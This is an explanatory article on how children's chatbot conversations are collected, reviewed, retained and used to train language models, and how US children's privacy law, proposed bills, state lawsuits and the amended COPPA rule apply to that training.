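# Training AI models on children's conversations: legal duties, consent and the limits of removal

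## How a child's conversation becomes training data

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time after a developer has trained them on very large amounts of existing text. Much of that text comes from the web, and some comes from users' conversations, which the companies store and use to train later models. Many users are minors (people under 18), and companies can use their conversational data to develop commercial products. This data consists of what they type, say or upload, the replies they receive and the records attached to both. Privacy law limits when a company may use it this way and whose permission the company needs. A company can delete a stored conversation fairly easily, but it is much harder to remove the conversation's effect from a model already trained on it.

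Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so every day. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that more than half had used a chatbot to look something up or to do schoolwork, while 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The survey did not include children under 13.

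Children's words also reach companies through voice assistants, toys and school accounts. A voice assistant can start by accident. Google warns that a noise resembling "Hey Google" may activate Gemini, and its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) allows it to use such recordings to improve its services, depending on the settings. Toys with a built-in chatbot similarly send a child's speech to a server. In schools, an administrator often controls the settings. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, reports that Google is adding a personalisation setting to under-18 school accounts that draws on students' saved activity unless someone opts out. Personalisation differs from training, but in both cases the use of children's data depends on who set the default.

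### From the keyboard to a dataset

Suppose a 12-year-old tells a chatbot that she is in Year 7, feels sick every morning before maths, and does not know how to tell her mother. Even without her name, the message reveals her approximate age, a health complaint and something about her family. The company also collects other data with the message. For Gemini, Google lists uploaded files and photos, voice recordings, the chatbot's replies, device identifiers and the user's general location.

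The company then stores the exchange, normally under the user's account. If the girl deletes it from her chat history, that copy is removed, but later stages create further copies, and each may have its own expiry date.

Early on, programs called classifiers score the conversation for signs of danger or rule-breaking, and people may review what the programs flag. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, specially trained reviewers assess signs of serious self-harm before the company alerts a linked parent. Refusing training does not end this safety screening. Google still uses chats to protect its service and users, with some human review, after a user turns off the setting that allows training.

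Other reviewers check the quality of replies. At Google, they read a subset of chats, judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside reviewer, but the reviewer still sees the words, which in the girl's case are the sensitive part. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of developers' privacy policies, notes that contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told journalists they routinely had access to identifying information. The journalists identified at least one person from the chats.

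Next, a person or, more often, software selects conversations for a dataset. At this stage a company can drop users who have opted out, drop minors if it has promised to, and strip personal details from the rest. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training datasets but gives little detail. Microsoft was more specific in the policies that King and colleagues read, listing names, phone numbers, addresses, device identifiers and sensitive personal data among the things it removes. A filter for names and numbers would leave the girl's message unchanged, but one for health information might catch it.

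### What training does with the message

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often only a few characters long. A common word may be one token, while an unusual surname may be split into several. The model consists of weights, billions of numbers used to calculate the probability of each possible next token from the tokens before it.

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. If the girl wrote "I feel sick every morning", the model might give "morning" a probability of 20% after the first four words. The training program calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would make "morning" more probable, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. At 20% the loss is about 1.61, and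 if the adjustment raised the probability to 25%, the loss would fall to about 1.39. The program repeats this across the whole dataset. The finished model has no file containing the girl's sentence, but traces of particular examples can remain in the weights.

Her message could enter training at several points. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns general patterns of language and facts about the world from a huge amount of text, of which one chat is a tiny part. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which might include her question with a sample answer written by a reviewer. Her message could also appear in preference data, which pair a message with two or more replies and a person's judgement of which is better. A developer can use these judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and then adjust the chatbot's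 weights so that its replies score higher. Her message would then have affected the weights of both models, even though the chatbot may never have been trained directly on her text.

Companies mostly write about "improving" or "training" their models without telling users which stages of training their chats will be used in. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, states in its notice on model training that it may use the same material at more than one stage and again for newer versions of its models, so a single conversation can be used to train several models.

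A conversation can also become training data through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply, which are easy to overlook. When a Claude user presses one, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, and it removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback. When a Gemini user who has refused training sends feedback, Google also receives the last 24 hours of their chats and may use them to develop its machine-learning technology. Google advises parents that a child who sees inappropriate content can mark it as a bad response. If the general feedback rule also applies to children's accounts, a child who follows that advice would send Google a day's conversation for review.

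### Training, memory and context

A chatbot can appear to have learned something about a user when no training has taken place. Within one conversation, the service feeds the earlier messages back into the model for each new reply. This input, called the context, affects the reply but does not change the model's weights.

Memory extends the same method across conversations. The service saves notes, or searches old chats, and inserts what seems relevant into the context of a new one. If the girl comes back a week later and the chatbot asks how maths is going, it is probably using a stored note. Deleting the note, along with any old chat that the service can still search, stops this. Training, by contrast, can influence replies to strangers, and deleting the original chat afterwards does not change the trained weights.

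The settings for training and memory are also separate. In ChatGPT, OpenAI puts the control for model improvement under "Data controls" and the controls for memory under "Personalization". A parent who turns off only memory has not opted the child's chats out of training. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories, and OpenAI does not train on them while they remain temporary. King and colleagues found no details in the policies on whether developers train on stored memories, as distinct from the chats themselves.

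### What developers disclose about minors

The Stanford study is the most systematic comparison of these policies. King and colleagues collected 28 documents that governed the chatbots of six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) as of May 2025, and coded them by hand, mainly against the principles of California's consumer privacy law. They concluded that all six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, while business customers were typically exempt. Four appeared to include children's chats.

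That last figure is partly inferred. Microsoft said it did not train on signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic did not accept minors, which leaves Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if the teenagers opted in. For the other three, the researchers inferred that the companies probably trained on teenagers' chats as they did on everyone else's, because they admitted users from 13 and described no different treatment for them. The inference is weaker for Amazon, which accepted 13-year-olds according to the paper's text but refused minors according to its summary table. The study also covers only what companies wrote, so it cannot show what went into any dataset.

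After the study's cut-off date, OpenAI introduced parental controls that include a way to opt a teenager out of model training. Its help page, which has no fixed date, lists the setting "Improve the model for everyone" as on by default for a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, so OpenAI may use the conversations unless the parent turns it off. Parents can also switch off saved memories, voice mode and image generation, and the teenager cannot reverse these choices while the accounts remain linked. Either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, in which case OpenAI notifies the parent, who loses control of the settings. OpenAI also cautions that some changes may apply only to new conversations. Linking does not give parents access to the chats, so they decide about training without knowing what their child has written.

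Google treats younger children more strictly than OpenAI treats teenagers. As of July 2026, a child under 13 can use Gemini only through a supervised account on which a parent has enabled it, and Google does not offer this in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Under-13s cannot use "Keep Activity", the setting that saves chats and permits training on them. When Google announced the service in 2025, it said it would not train its models on these children's activity, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's Gemini AI will soon be accessible to kids under 13*. Google now says Keep Activity is on by default for users aged 18 or over, which fits the opt-in for teenagers that King and colleagues found.

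Until 25 September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Since then, it has been able to use them unless the user disables the setting (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). The company still requires users to be at least 18, and it now enforces this partly with age signals from app stores, which it did not do when the Stanford team looked (Anthropic, *Minimum age requirement access restriction*). A 15-year-old who gets past these checks has the same account and training settings as an adult.

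Meta's position is known only from King and colleagues, who described it as of May 2025. Meta accepted users from age 13, described no exception for minors, and offered no clear way to opt out of training on chats. It also trained on posts, photos and captions from its other products, but not on private messages.

The Stanford sample did not include Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters. Its privacy policy sets a minimum age of 13, or 16 in the EEA and the United Kingdom, and allows the company to use personal data to train its models, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks online terms. The privacy company DeleteMe reports that Character.AI lets users in the EEA and the United Kingdom opt out of training. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar minors from its chats, which Fortune (2025) called a dramatic change of policy. Australia's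 online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that under-18s have had no open-ended chat there since 25 November 2025, although they can still use other features. The ban does not by itself remove minors' earlier conversations from a dataset or a model.

Companies keep a conversation for different lengths of time depending on what has happened to it. The retention periods below for Google and Anthropic come from Google and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, both as of July 2026. Those for OpenAI and Meta come from King and colleagues and date from May 2025.

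| Provider | Record | Time kept |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Saved Gemini chats | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Google | Temporary chats, and chats with Keep Activity off | 72 hours, or up to 3 years if the user sends feedback |
| Google | Chats that human reviewers have read | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the original |
| Anthropic | Chats that the user deletes | Up to 30 days in back-end storage |
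| Anthropic | Chats that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Anthropic | Chats flagged for breaking the rules | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 for the safety scores |
| OpenAI | Ordinary chats | Some indefinitely |
| OpenAI | Temporary chats | 30 days |
| Meta | Chats with Meta AI | No fixed limit |

A US rule sets its own limits on how long data from children under 13 can be kept. None of these limits applies to a model's weights. Anthropic says that if a user withdraws permission, it will leave their chats out of future training, but the chats will remain in training runs already in progress and in models already trained.

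The treatment of the 12-year-old's message could therefore depend on which account she uses. Google has promised not to train on it if she sends it from her own supervised Gemini account. If she uses a ChatGPT account that she opened with a false birth date, training is on unless someone has switched it off. If she uses her mother's Gemini account, where Keep Activity is on by default, Google stores the message as an adult's.

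## Whose conversation it is, and when a company is taken to know

Children's privacy laws generally protect a chat only if it is personal data and the company knows, or is legally treated as knowing, that the person it relates to is a minor. Personal data is information that someone could connect to a particular person. A form that asks for name and date of birth establishes both conditions if the answers are honest, but a conversation may not establish either, for example when a 12-year-old uses her mother's account.

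### Why removing names is not enough

The *Youth AI Privacy Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that has not become law, defines personal data with chatbots in mind. The definition covers what a user types or uploads, and what a company infers from it, if the information is "reasonably linkable, alone or in combination with other information" to a person or device. The GDPR similarly covers information that could identify a person indirectly. The COPPA rule lists specific items, including names, voice recordings and device identifiers, and adds any other information about the child that a company combines with one of them. A chat stored under a user's account will normally meet all three definitions. It is harder to say whether the chat still meets them after the company has de-identified it by cutting the link to the account and removing the names.

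Suppose a boy writes, "I'm in goal for the Larkmoor under-13s on Saturday but my insulin pump keeps failing. Mum and Dad are splitting up so I don't want to bother them." The message contains no one's name. Larkmoor, an invented school, might have 1,200 pupils, of whom 14 play for the under-13s, and probably only one of those is a goalkeeper with an insulin pump. A teammate or teacher who read the message would know who wrote it and learn that his parents are separating.

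Even without the school's name, a reader could probably identify the boy from his goalkeeping and his pump. If eight schools play in the local league, there are only about 112 players to consider.

A filter for names and numbers would miss "in goal" and "pump". These are ordinary words that identify the boy only in combination, and he might mention them weeks apart. A filter for health information could remove the pump but leave the school and his position in the team. Software could rewrite the whole message as "a child with a medical condition is worried about a match". That would protect him fairly well, but it would remove most of what is useful to a developer who wants examples of how children talk about their worries.

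The company can identify him more easily. If the original message is still in his account, a search for a few of his words will find it, so a copy without the account number can still be linked to him for as long as the original exists. Once the company has deleted the original, whether he can be identified depends more on who can read the copy and what else they know.

### Four standards of knowledge

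**Actual knowledge** is the least demanding standard for companies. Under COPPA, a general-audience service takes on duties towards a child when it actually knows that the child is under 13. It might learn this from a birth date or a parent's complaint, but it has no general duty to investigate, so the standard favours companies that do not ask users their age.

Florida tried to get around this difficulty when it sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the state alleges that OpenAI has actual knowledge of use by under-13s because the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification. The argument looks weak as reported. A company that checks no one's age may well suspect it has child users, but the lack of a check does not show that it knows who they are. Evidence that OpenAI's staff had read chats in which children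 gave their ages would be stronger.

COPPA also applies to a service **directed to children**, whatever the company knows about each user. Regulators look at factors such as the subject matter, cartoon characters and the actual audience. A talking toy for six-year-olds would almost certainly qualify, while a general chatbot probably would not. If children are the main audience, the company has to treat every user as a child. If they are a secondary audience, it may ask users' ages first and apply COPPA's protections only to those who say they are under 13.

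The Youth AI Privacy Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would go further for general services. It protects everyone under 18 and defines knowledge as actual knowledge or knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". A court could then ask what the company should have concluded from the information it had. The definition does not list the circumstances that count, but a stated school year, a link to a parent's account and the company's own estimate of the user's age would be obvious candidates.

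California has largely stopped relying on whether a company knows that a user is a minor. The governor approved SB 1119, a law on companion chatbots, on 10 September 2026, according to the enacted text in *SB 1119* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy. The law deletes earlier duties that applied only when an operator had that knowledge. Under section 21811, an operator must instead either **determine each user's age or give children's protections to everyone**. The section has no start date of its own, but the main protections begin on 1 July 2027. Like the Senate bill, SB 1119 restricts training on minors' conversations.

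An operator that chooses to determine a user's age starts with California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which requires an app to request the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store. Under the law as enacted in 2025, the account holder enters the age when setting up the device, and nobody has to check a document. An app developer that receives the age bracket counts as having actual knowledge of it, and needs clear and convincing information to treat the user as belonging to a different one. If the operator cannot determine age this way, for example because a child opens the chatbot in a browser that doesn't send an age bracket, it must use the age test in a separate California law on addictive social media feeds.

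An operator that protects everyone does not need to know a user's age unless it wants to relax the default settings for children. These settings turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The operator may relax them for a user only if it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. Under COPPA, by contrast, actual knowledge that a user is a child triggers protection.

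### Four difficult users

The table applies these standards to four users. The COPPA columns concern children under 13, and the other two concern anyone under 18.

| User | Actual knowledge (COPPA) | Directed to children (COPPA) | Fairly implied (Senate bill) | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 12-year-old who enters 13 | Unprotected until the company learns her age | Protected if children are the main audience | Protected, since 13 is under 18 | Protected |
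| Siblings on a parent's account | Unprotected unless the company learns of them | Protected if children are the main audience | Depends on what the chats reveal | An adult signal hides them; protection for everyone covers them |
| An adult describing a child's illness | Outside the rule | Treated as a child's chat if children are the main audience | Outside the training ban | Covered only if the operator protects everyone |
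| A user rated 60% likely to be a minor | Probably not known | The score is irrelevant if children are the main audience | Arguable | The age signal normally prevails over the score |

The 12-year-old's lie matters only because COPPA protection ends at 13. Under the other two laws, she would have to claim to be 18 for the lie to matter. Even under COPPA, the lie may not protect the company for long. If she tells the chatbot her school year and a human reviewer reads it, the company has much better evidence of her age than the birth date she entered. It is less clear whether a company knows something that only its software has processed. A company may scan every message for signs of danger, and it could reasonably argue that nobody learned the user's age from a program designed to detect self-harm. That defence would be weaker if the company also ran a program to estimate age.

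The siblings' case is difficult because several people use one account. If a company estimates age from the whole account, a mother's questions about tax and her son's questions about dinosaurs may together look like those of an ordinary adult. The company could assess each conversation separately, but a short one provides little evidence. California's age signal could make the problem worse if the children use a device that their mother set up for herself, because the operator would receive an apparently authoritative signal that wrongly identifies them as adults.

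A company could leave out every chat written by a minor and still train on many details of children's lives, because adults write about children too. COPPA covers personal information that a company collects from a child, so it doesn't cover what a father tells a general chatbot about his daughter's epilepsy. The training ban in the Senate bill also depends on the user being a minor. The conversation may still be the daughter's personal data, though, and the GDPR protects her whoever typed it.

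### Estimating age from conversations

A company can build an age-prediction model by training a classifier on accounts whose holders' ages it already knows. The classifier uses clues such as the topics discussed, the spelling, the hours of use and the birth date entered to estimate the probability that a user is a minor. If these estimates are well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 users rated at 60% are minors. The classifier may mistake a teacher who prepares homework for a pupil, or a 17-year-old who drafts formal letters for an adult.

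A single accuracy figure can hide how many people an age classifier gets wrong. If a hypothetical service had a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its classifier correctly identified 90% of each group, it would flag 90,000 minors and 90,000 of the 900,000 adults. Half of those flagged would be adults, and 10,000 minors would go undetected. Lowering the score at which the company treats someone as a minor would catch more of those 10,000 but misclassify more adults.

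What the company should do about a 60% score depends on how bad each mistake would be. The odds are three to two that the user is a minor, so the company should leave the chats out of training if wrongly using a minor's chats is more than two-thirds as bad as wrongly leaving out an adult's. Most people would probably think it much worse than that, since an adult loses almost nothing when a company does not train on their chats. If it were nine times as bad, the company should leave out the chats of anyone with a score above 10%. A two-hour daily limit is a bigger imposition on an adult, so it would make sense to require a higher score for that.

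OpenAI said in June 2026 that it defaults to its more protective experience for users "whose age we are not confident" about, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The 60% user would presumably be among them. That does not necessarily keep the user's chats out of training, because OpenAI leaves training on by default even for teenagers with linked accounts.

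The U.S. Senate bill could also make age prediction harder, because a developer needs examples of minors' chats to train an age classifier, and the bill would forbid a company to train any machine-learning system on a known minor's personal data. The bill makes exceptions for testing for, identifying and addressing risks of harm to users. An age classifier might qualify, since its purpose is to protect minors, but the bill does not list age prediction among the exceptions. The classifier's score would also be personal data under the bill, because the definition includes inferences linked to a person.

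#### When the company finds out too late

Suppose a company trains on a user's chats for a year and then discovers that the user is 15. The Senate bill's ban applies to a company "with knowledge", so the earlier training would probably be lawful if nothing had pointed to the user's age. If the user had mentioned their school year and the company had ignored it, the company might be taken to have known from that day. After discovering the user's age, the company could not use the stored chats in a new training run. The ban contains no instruction about models the company has already trained.

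To comply, the company has to find the child's chats, which may be impossible if it has de-identified them by separating them from accounts, as Anthropic and Google do at some stages. This separation protects the user's privacy from whoever handles the data. The company could still find the chats if it kept a separate, restricted record of which account supplied each training example, but the examples would then remain linkable to the child.

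The user's age at the time of each chat matters too. A user who proves at 18 that she is an adult may have two years of chats on the same account from when she was 16 and 17. A company that records only her current status would treat those chats as an adult's.

### Does protecting minors mean checking everyone?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, opposes the Senate bill even though it likes some of its privacy rules. Daly (2026), in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, objects that the bill protects only certain users' information. A company that owes minors special treatment has to find out which users are minors, and EFF expects it to do so with age gates for everyone. An adult might then have to hand over an identity document before asking about a rash. EFF had already argued in *Age Verification Harms Users of All Ages* (2024) that no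 method of age verification both protects privacy and is entirely accurate.

The bill does not require anyone to verify ages, and Public Knowledge, another digital-rights group, supports it partly for that reason. Straight Arrow's *The privacy paradox* quotes Public Knowledge policy analyst Morgan Wilsmann as saying the bill avoids "untenable age-verification requirements". The group also notes that federal courts have struck down similar child-safety laws because they mandated age gates. The Electronic Privacy Information Center also supports the bill, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in August 2026. Some other critics have the opposite worry to EFF's, that companies could avoid the bill's duties by claiming not to know how old their users are.

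EFF's answer to Public Knowledge is that a law can require age checks without mentioning them. Writing about other bills, EFF called such laws "implicit age verification mandates", because a platform that faces liability over minors must either check ages or restrict everyone. How far this applies to the Youth AI Privacy Act depends on how courts would read "fairly implied". If they considered only information a company already had, it could comply by acting on clear signs of age in its own records. If they faulted companies for failing to look for more, companies would probably have to check ages or restrict everyone, as EFF predicts. Because the wording allows both readings, a cautious company might start checking ages before any court had decided.

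EFF would prefer the same limits on training and profiling for all users. It also objects to the bill's exception for addressing "harm to users", which it considers vague and thinks encourages companies to collect more data from young people. The second objection goes beyond the text, which permits companies to process a minor's data for this purpose but does not require them to collect more. But EFF is right that the exception is vague, as the example of the age classifier shows.

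California's law gives operators a version of what EFF wants, because an operator can avoid age checks by applying the limits on data use to every user. It then gives up most of its adult users' conversations as training material. Companies that value those conversations will therefore have a commercial reason to check ages, and adults who want memory turned on will have a reason to prove theirs.

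### The states' claims against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports a secondary allegation that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent or taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. A proposed class action over children's data, *Doe v. OpenAI*, had reached a federal court the day before the states sued.

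The claims vary with each state's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes three of the complaints in some detail:

- Arizona treats the lack of adequate age verification as part of an unfair product design, under its general consumer protection law.
- Arkansas relies on a statute about children's and teenagers' privacy. It alleges that OpenAI broke the statute's rules on collecting, using and keeping minors' data, including by collecting personal information for targeted advertising.
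- Montana alleges under its consumer privacy law that OpenAI took minors' data and precise locations without consent.

Nebraska bases part of its case on a law about online services that minors use and cites duties to identify users' ages, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026).

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will work with experts on more. In August, the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The states' claims remain allegations. A finding that OpenAI's age checks were inadequate would not by itself establish that it trained a model on a particular child's chats.

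Iowa seeks some of the broadest data remedies. Radar Digital reports that the state wants OpenAI to delete all data it obtained from Iowa residents before a ruling. The state also wants the company to adopt age verification and obtain informed consent before collecting sensitive personal information. If the court ordered age verification, adults in Iowa could face the kind of age check that EFF opposes.

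## What the US children's privacy rule requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) through a rule on data collected online from children under 13. The FTC amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with nearly all of it (FTC, 2025). It also published a long commentary in which it responds to public comments on the draft and explains how it interprets the rule's wording. The rule does not mention AI training, and the FTC's only direct statement on the subject is in the commentary.

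Suppose a small company runs Rexy, a dinosaur chatbot for children aged six to ten, and an eight-year-old called Leo wants to use it. Rexy is directed to children, so the company has COPPA duties towards Leo whether or not it knows his age.

### Notice and consent

Before Rexy collects personal information from Leo, the company must notify his parent and obtain verifiable parental consent, using a method reasonably designed to show that the person agreeing is his parent. The notice must list what the company intends to collect, how it intends to use it, and which third parties would receive it and why. It may identify those third parties by name or by category, but a fuller notice on the company's website must give both.

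Children's advocates asked the FTC to make companies say in their notices what each item of data is used for. The FTC declined, because it thought this would sometimes make notices too complicated. In Rexy's notice, the company could therefore list "messages, voice recordings and device numbers" in one sentence and "answering questions and training our models" in the next, without telling Leo's mother whether his recordings are used for training. It is less clear whether the company could write only "improving our services". The rule requires a notice to be complete and understandable, and few parents would guess from that phrase that the company meant to train a language model on their child's messages.

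The company needs consent before it collects or uses the information, and fresh consent for any material change. If Rexy's first notice mentioned only answering questions, a later decision to train on the stored chats would probably be such a change, though the rule leaves some room for argument. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, complained when it adopted the amendments that they do not "define materiality with any specificity", according to *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement*, a note by the law firm McDermott.

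A parent can consent by, for example, signing a form, paying with a card or showing identification on a video call. A company that does not disclose children's information to others may use an easier method, an email or text message followed by a confirmation. The FTC does not allow companies that disclose the information to use this method, because it makes it easier for a child to pose as a parent.

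One exception lets a company collect a persistent identifier, such as a device number, without consent if it uses the identifier only to run the service and collects no other personal information. Once Rexy stores Leo's messages with his device number, anything in them about him or his parents is also personal information, so the company cannot rely on this exception to keep his chats or train on them.

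### Limits on collection and retention

A company may not make a child disclose more personal information than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. Consent does not lift this limit. Rexy can answer Leo's question about volcanoes without his surname or the name of his school.

This limit is difficult to apply to training, because Leo discloses nothing extra when the company reuses a message he had to send anyway. The limit would matter more if the company designed Rexy to ask Leo about his family to collect richer training data. In comments to the FTC, Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, argued that the limit also rules out common forms of behavioural tracking on children's sites, even with a parent's consent. The FTC wrote that it was not trying to ban behavioural advertising that a parent had agreed to, and it would probably take the same view of training.

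A company must delete a child's information once it no longer reasonably needs it for the specific purposes it was collected for, and may never keep it indefinitely. The company must publish a written policy that sets out those purposes, the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it. The FTC accepts, for instance, that a company may keep data for a set period after a child last uses the service, if it has a business reason and explains this in the policy. As of May 2025, OpenAI kept some ordinary chats indefinitely, which it could not lawfully do with chats it knew came from children under 13.

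The rule sets no maximum retention period. Ferguson objected that it leaves "indefinitely" undefined, and McDermott warns that a company could set an excessive period while technically complying. A policy of deleting Leo's chats after 25 years, when he would be 33, would contain a timeframe, but it is hard to think of a purpose for which Rexy would need them that long.

### Voice recordings

A company does not need a parent's consent to collect a recording of a child's voice if it meets all of these conditions:

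- It collects no other personal information.
- It uses the recording only to respond to the child's specific request.
- It does not disclose the recording.
- It deletes the recording immediately after responding.

If a child asks a talking toy what a stegosaurus ate, the toy's maker can convert the speech to text, answer the question and delete the sound file. It cannot keep the file to train a speech model. The company must still describe on its website how it handles these recordings.

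The exception may be narrower in practice than it appears. An internet-connected toy usually sends a device number with the recording, and that number is often personal information itself, in which case the first condition, read literally, would not be met. The rule is also unclear about transcripts. A company could argue that deleting the sound is enough to comply, but a transcript stored with Leo's device number would be personal information if it said anything about him, and the company would need another basis for keeping it. The FTC rejected a request to extend the exception to photographs of children's faces.

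### The FTC's statement on AI training

Under the amended rule, a parent can let a company collect and use a child's information but refuse its disclosure to third parties. The company must get separate consent for the disclosure unless it is "integral" to the service. Commenters including Common Sense Media and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to make clear that disclosure for AI training is never integral.

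The FTC described integral disclosures as those "necessary to provide the product or service the consumer is asking for". Disclosures made in exchange for payment, for advertising, or "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral and require separate consent.

The statement covers only disclosures of a child's personal information to third parties. It does not ban them, and it does not mention a company that trains a model on chats it collected itself. It is also commentary, so a court could treat it as good evidence of what "integral" means but would not be bound by it as it is by the rule.

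Where the statement applies, parents can refuse to let the company disclose their child's information. The FTC wants parents to consent to disclosure through a separate action from the main consent, although both can be part of the same sign-up process. The company also may not shut a child out because the parent refuses. The FTC had proposed writing this prohibition into the new provision but removed it, explaining that the prohibition had existed since 1999 and had not changed. Leo's mother can therefore tell Rexy's owner not to give his chats to an AI developer, and he can keep using Rexy.

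Many chatbots for children run on a model rented from a larger developer, which may count as a third party depending on how it uses the children's messages. If the developer processes Leo's messages only to produce Rexy's replies, it is either supporting the service or receiving a disclosure integral to it, and the main consent is enough. If it also keeps the messages to train its own models, it becomes a third party because it is using them for its own purpose. A company in the same corporate group as Rexy's owner may also be a third party, because the FTC wrote that separate consent is needed for disclosure to "any entity other than the one providing the subject website or online service", except entities that support the service.

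| What happens to Leo's chats | Consent probably needed |
|---|---|
| An outside developer uses them only to produce replies | The main consent |
| The outside developer also trains its models on them | Separate consent |
| An AI laboratory owned by the same group trains on them | Separate consent, though a group might argue that it is a single operator |
| Rexy's owner trains its own model on them | The main consent, if the notice covers training |
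| Rexy's owner sells them without names or device numbers | None for disclosure if they are no longer identifiable, which may be hard to show |

Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned an auction for 1 December. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the first bidder offered $10 million for data that includes users' accounts and chats. The sale covers the chats of 2.1 million minors, and 42 attorneys general opposed it, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The company argues that its privacy policy permits the transfer. The judge did not require an independent privacy ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

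COPPA probably protects only a small part of this data. Character.AI set its minimum age at 13, so most of the 2.1 million are presumably teenagers, to whom the rule does not apply. A sale for money is a clear example of a disclosure that is not integral to the service, but for under-13s, whether the sale counts as a disclosure to a third party may depend on what the buyer does. A buyer that took over the app could argue that it had become the operator, but one that wanted the chats only as training data could not.

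### When a company trains on its own chats

If Rexy's owner trains its own model, it does not disclose Leo's information to a third party, so the statement about AI does not apply. The company still needs consent, because training is a use of that information, but it is unclear whether the main consent is enough.

The best evidence that one consent is enough comes from the FTC's discussion of retention. Its draft would have barred companies from keeping children's data for a "secondary purpose". The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asked whether improving a product counted as a secondary purpose. The FTC removed the phrase and explained that a company may collect data for several purposes, including improving its service, as long as it discloses each one along with the business need and a timeframe for deletion. On this reading, a company can train on children's chats with one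 consent if it tells parents plainly about the training and sets a date for deleting the chats.

A narrower reading would allow the company to improve Rexy but not to build a general model that it sells to banks. This reading is persuasive if the company's notice promised only to "improve Rexy", but less so if the notice disclosed the wider purpose, because the FTC's explanation extends to "any other purpose" that a company sets out in its notice.

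The strictest reading is that training a model is never reasonably necessary for a child's service, so a company may not keep chats for training at all. Common Sense Media proposed a milder approach in which companies would remove identities from most or all children's data used in machine learning and aggregate it, but the FTC did not include this in the rule. Supporters of a strict reading can cite the FTC's 2023 case over children's recordings on Amazon's Alexa, but that case ended in a settlement and also involved broken promises about deletion.

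No court has chosen between these readings. The first fits the text and the commentary best, but it gives parents much less control than they have over outside training. Leo's mother has no right to accept Rexy's data collection and refuse only the company's own training. She can forbid further use of his information at any time, but the company may then end his access, subject to the limit on demanding unnecessary data. She could argue that this limit protects him, because Rexy can answer questions without training on them. The company's reply, which is closer to the rule's wording, would be that the limit concerns what a child has to disclose, and Leo discloses the same words whether or not the company trains on them.

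A small company that sends chats to an outside developer for training needs separate consent, while a large developer that trains on chats from its own children's chatbot may not. This is odd, because the child's words could be used to train the same kind of model in both cases.

### When a model repeats a child's words

A language model sometimes memorises part of its training data and can later reproduce it. Suppose Leo tells Rexy his full name and address, the company trains on the chat, and a stranger who types "My name is Leo" receives both in reply. The company may have disclosed Leo's personal information even though it never sent the chat to anyone.

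The rule's definition of disclosure includes making a child's information publicly available in identifiable form "by any means", and it does not require intent. If anyone can use the chatbot and an ordinary question produces Leo's address, that seems to meet the definition. The rule's notice requirements also treat the public as a possible third party.

A company could answer that the definition's examples, such as public postings, message boards and chat rooms, all involve information placed where other people can find it. An address that appears only after an expert has tried thousands of carefully chosen prompts is not available in that sense. It would also not be a disclosure if the model repeated Leo's worry about a spelling test without anything that identified him.

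Both arguments are untested, and the better answer probably depends on how easily the model reproduces the child's words. If this counts as disclosure, the company would have needed separate consent before training and could not have relied on the simpler email or text method. Its best defence might be that it removed names and addresses before training. Under the rule, a company does not "collect" information from a child's public post if it takes reasonable measures to delete all or virtually all of that information before publication. That provision was written for posts, but a court might apply similar reasoning to training.

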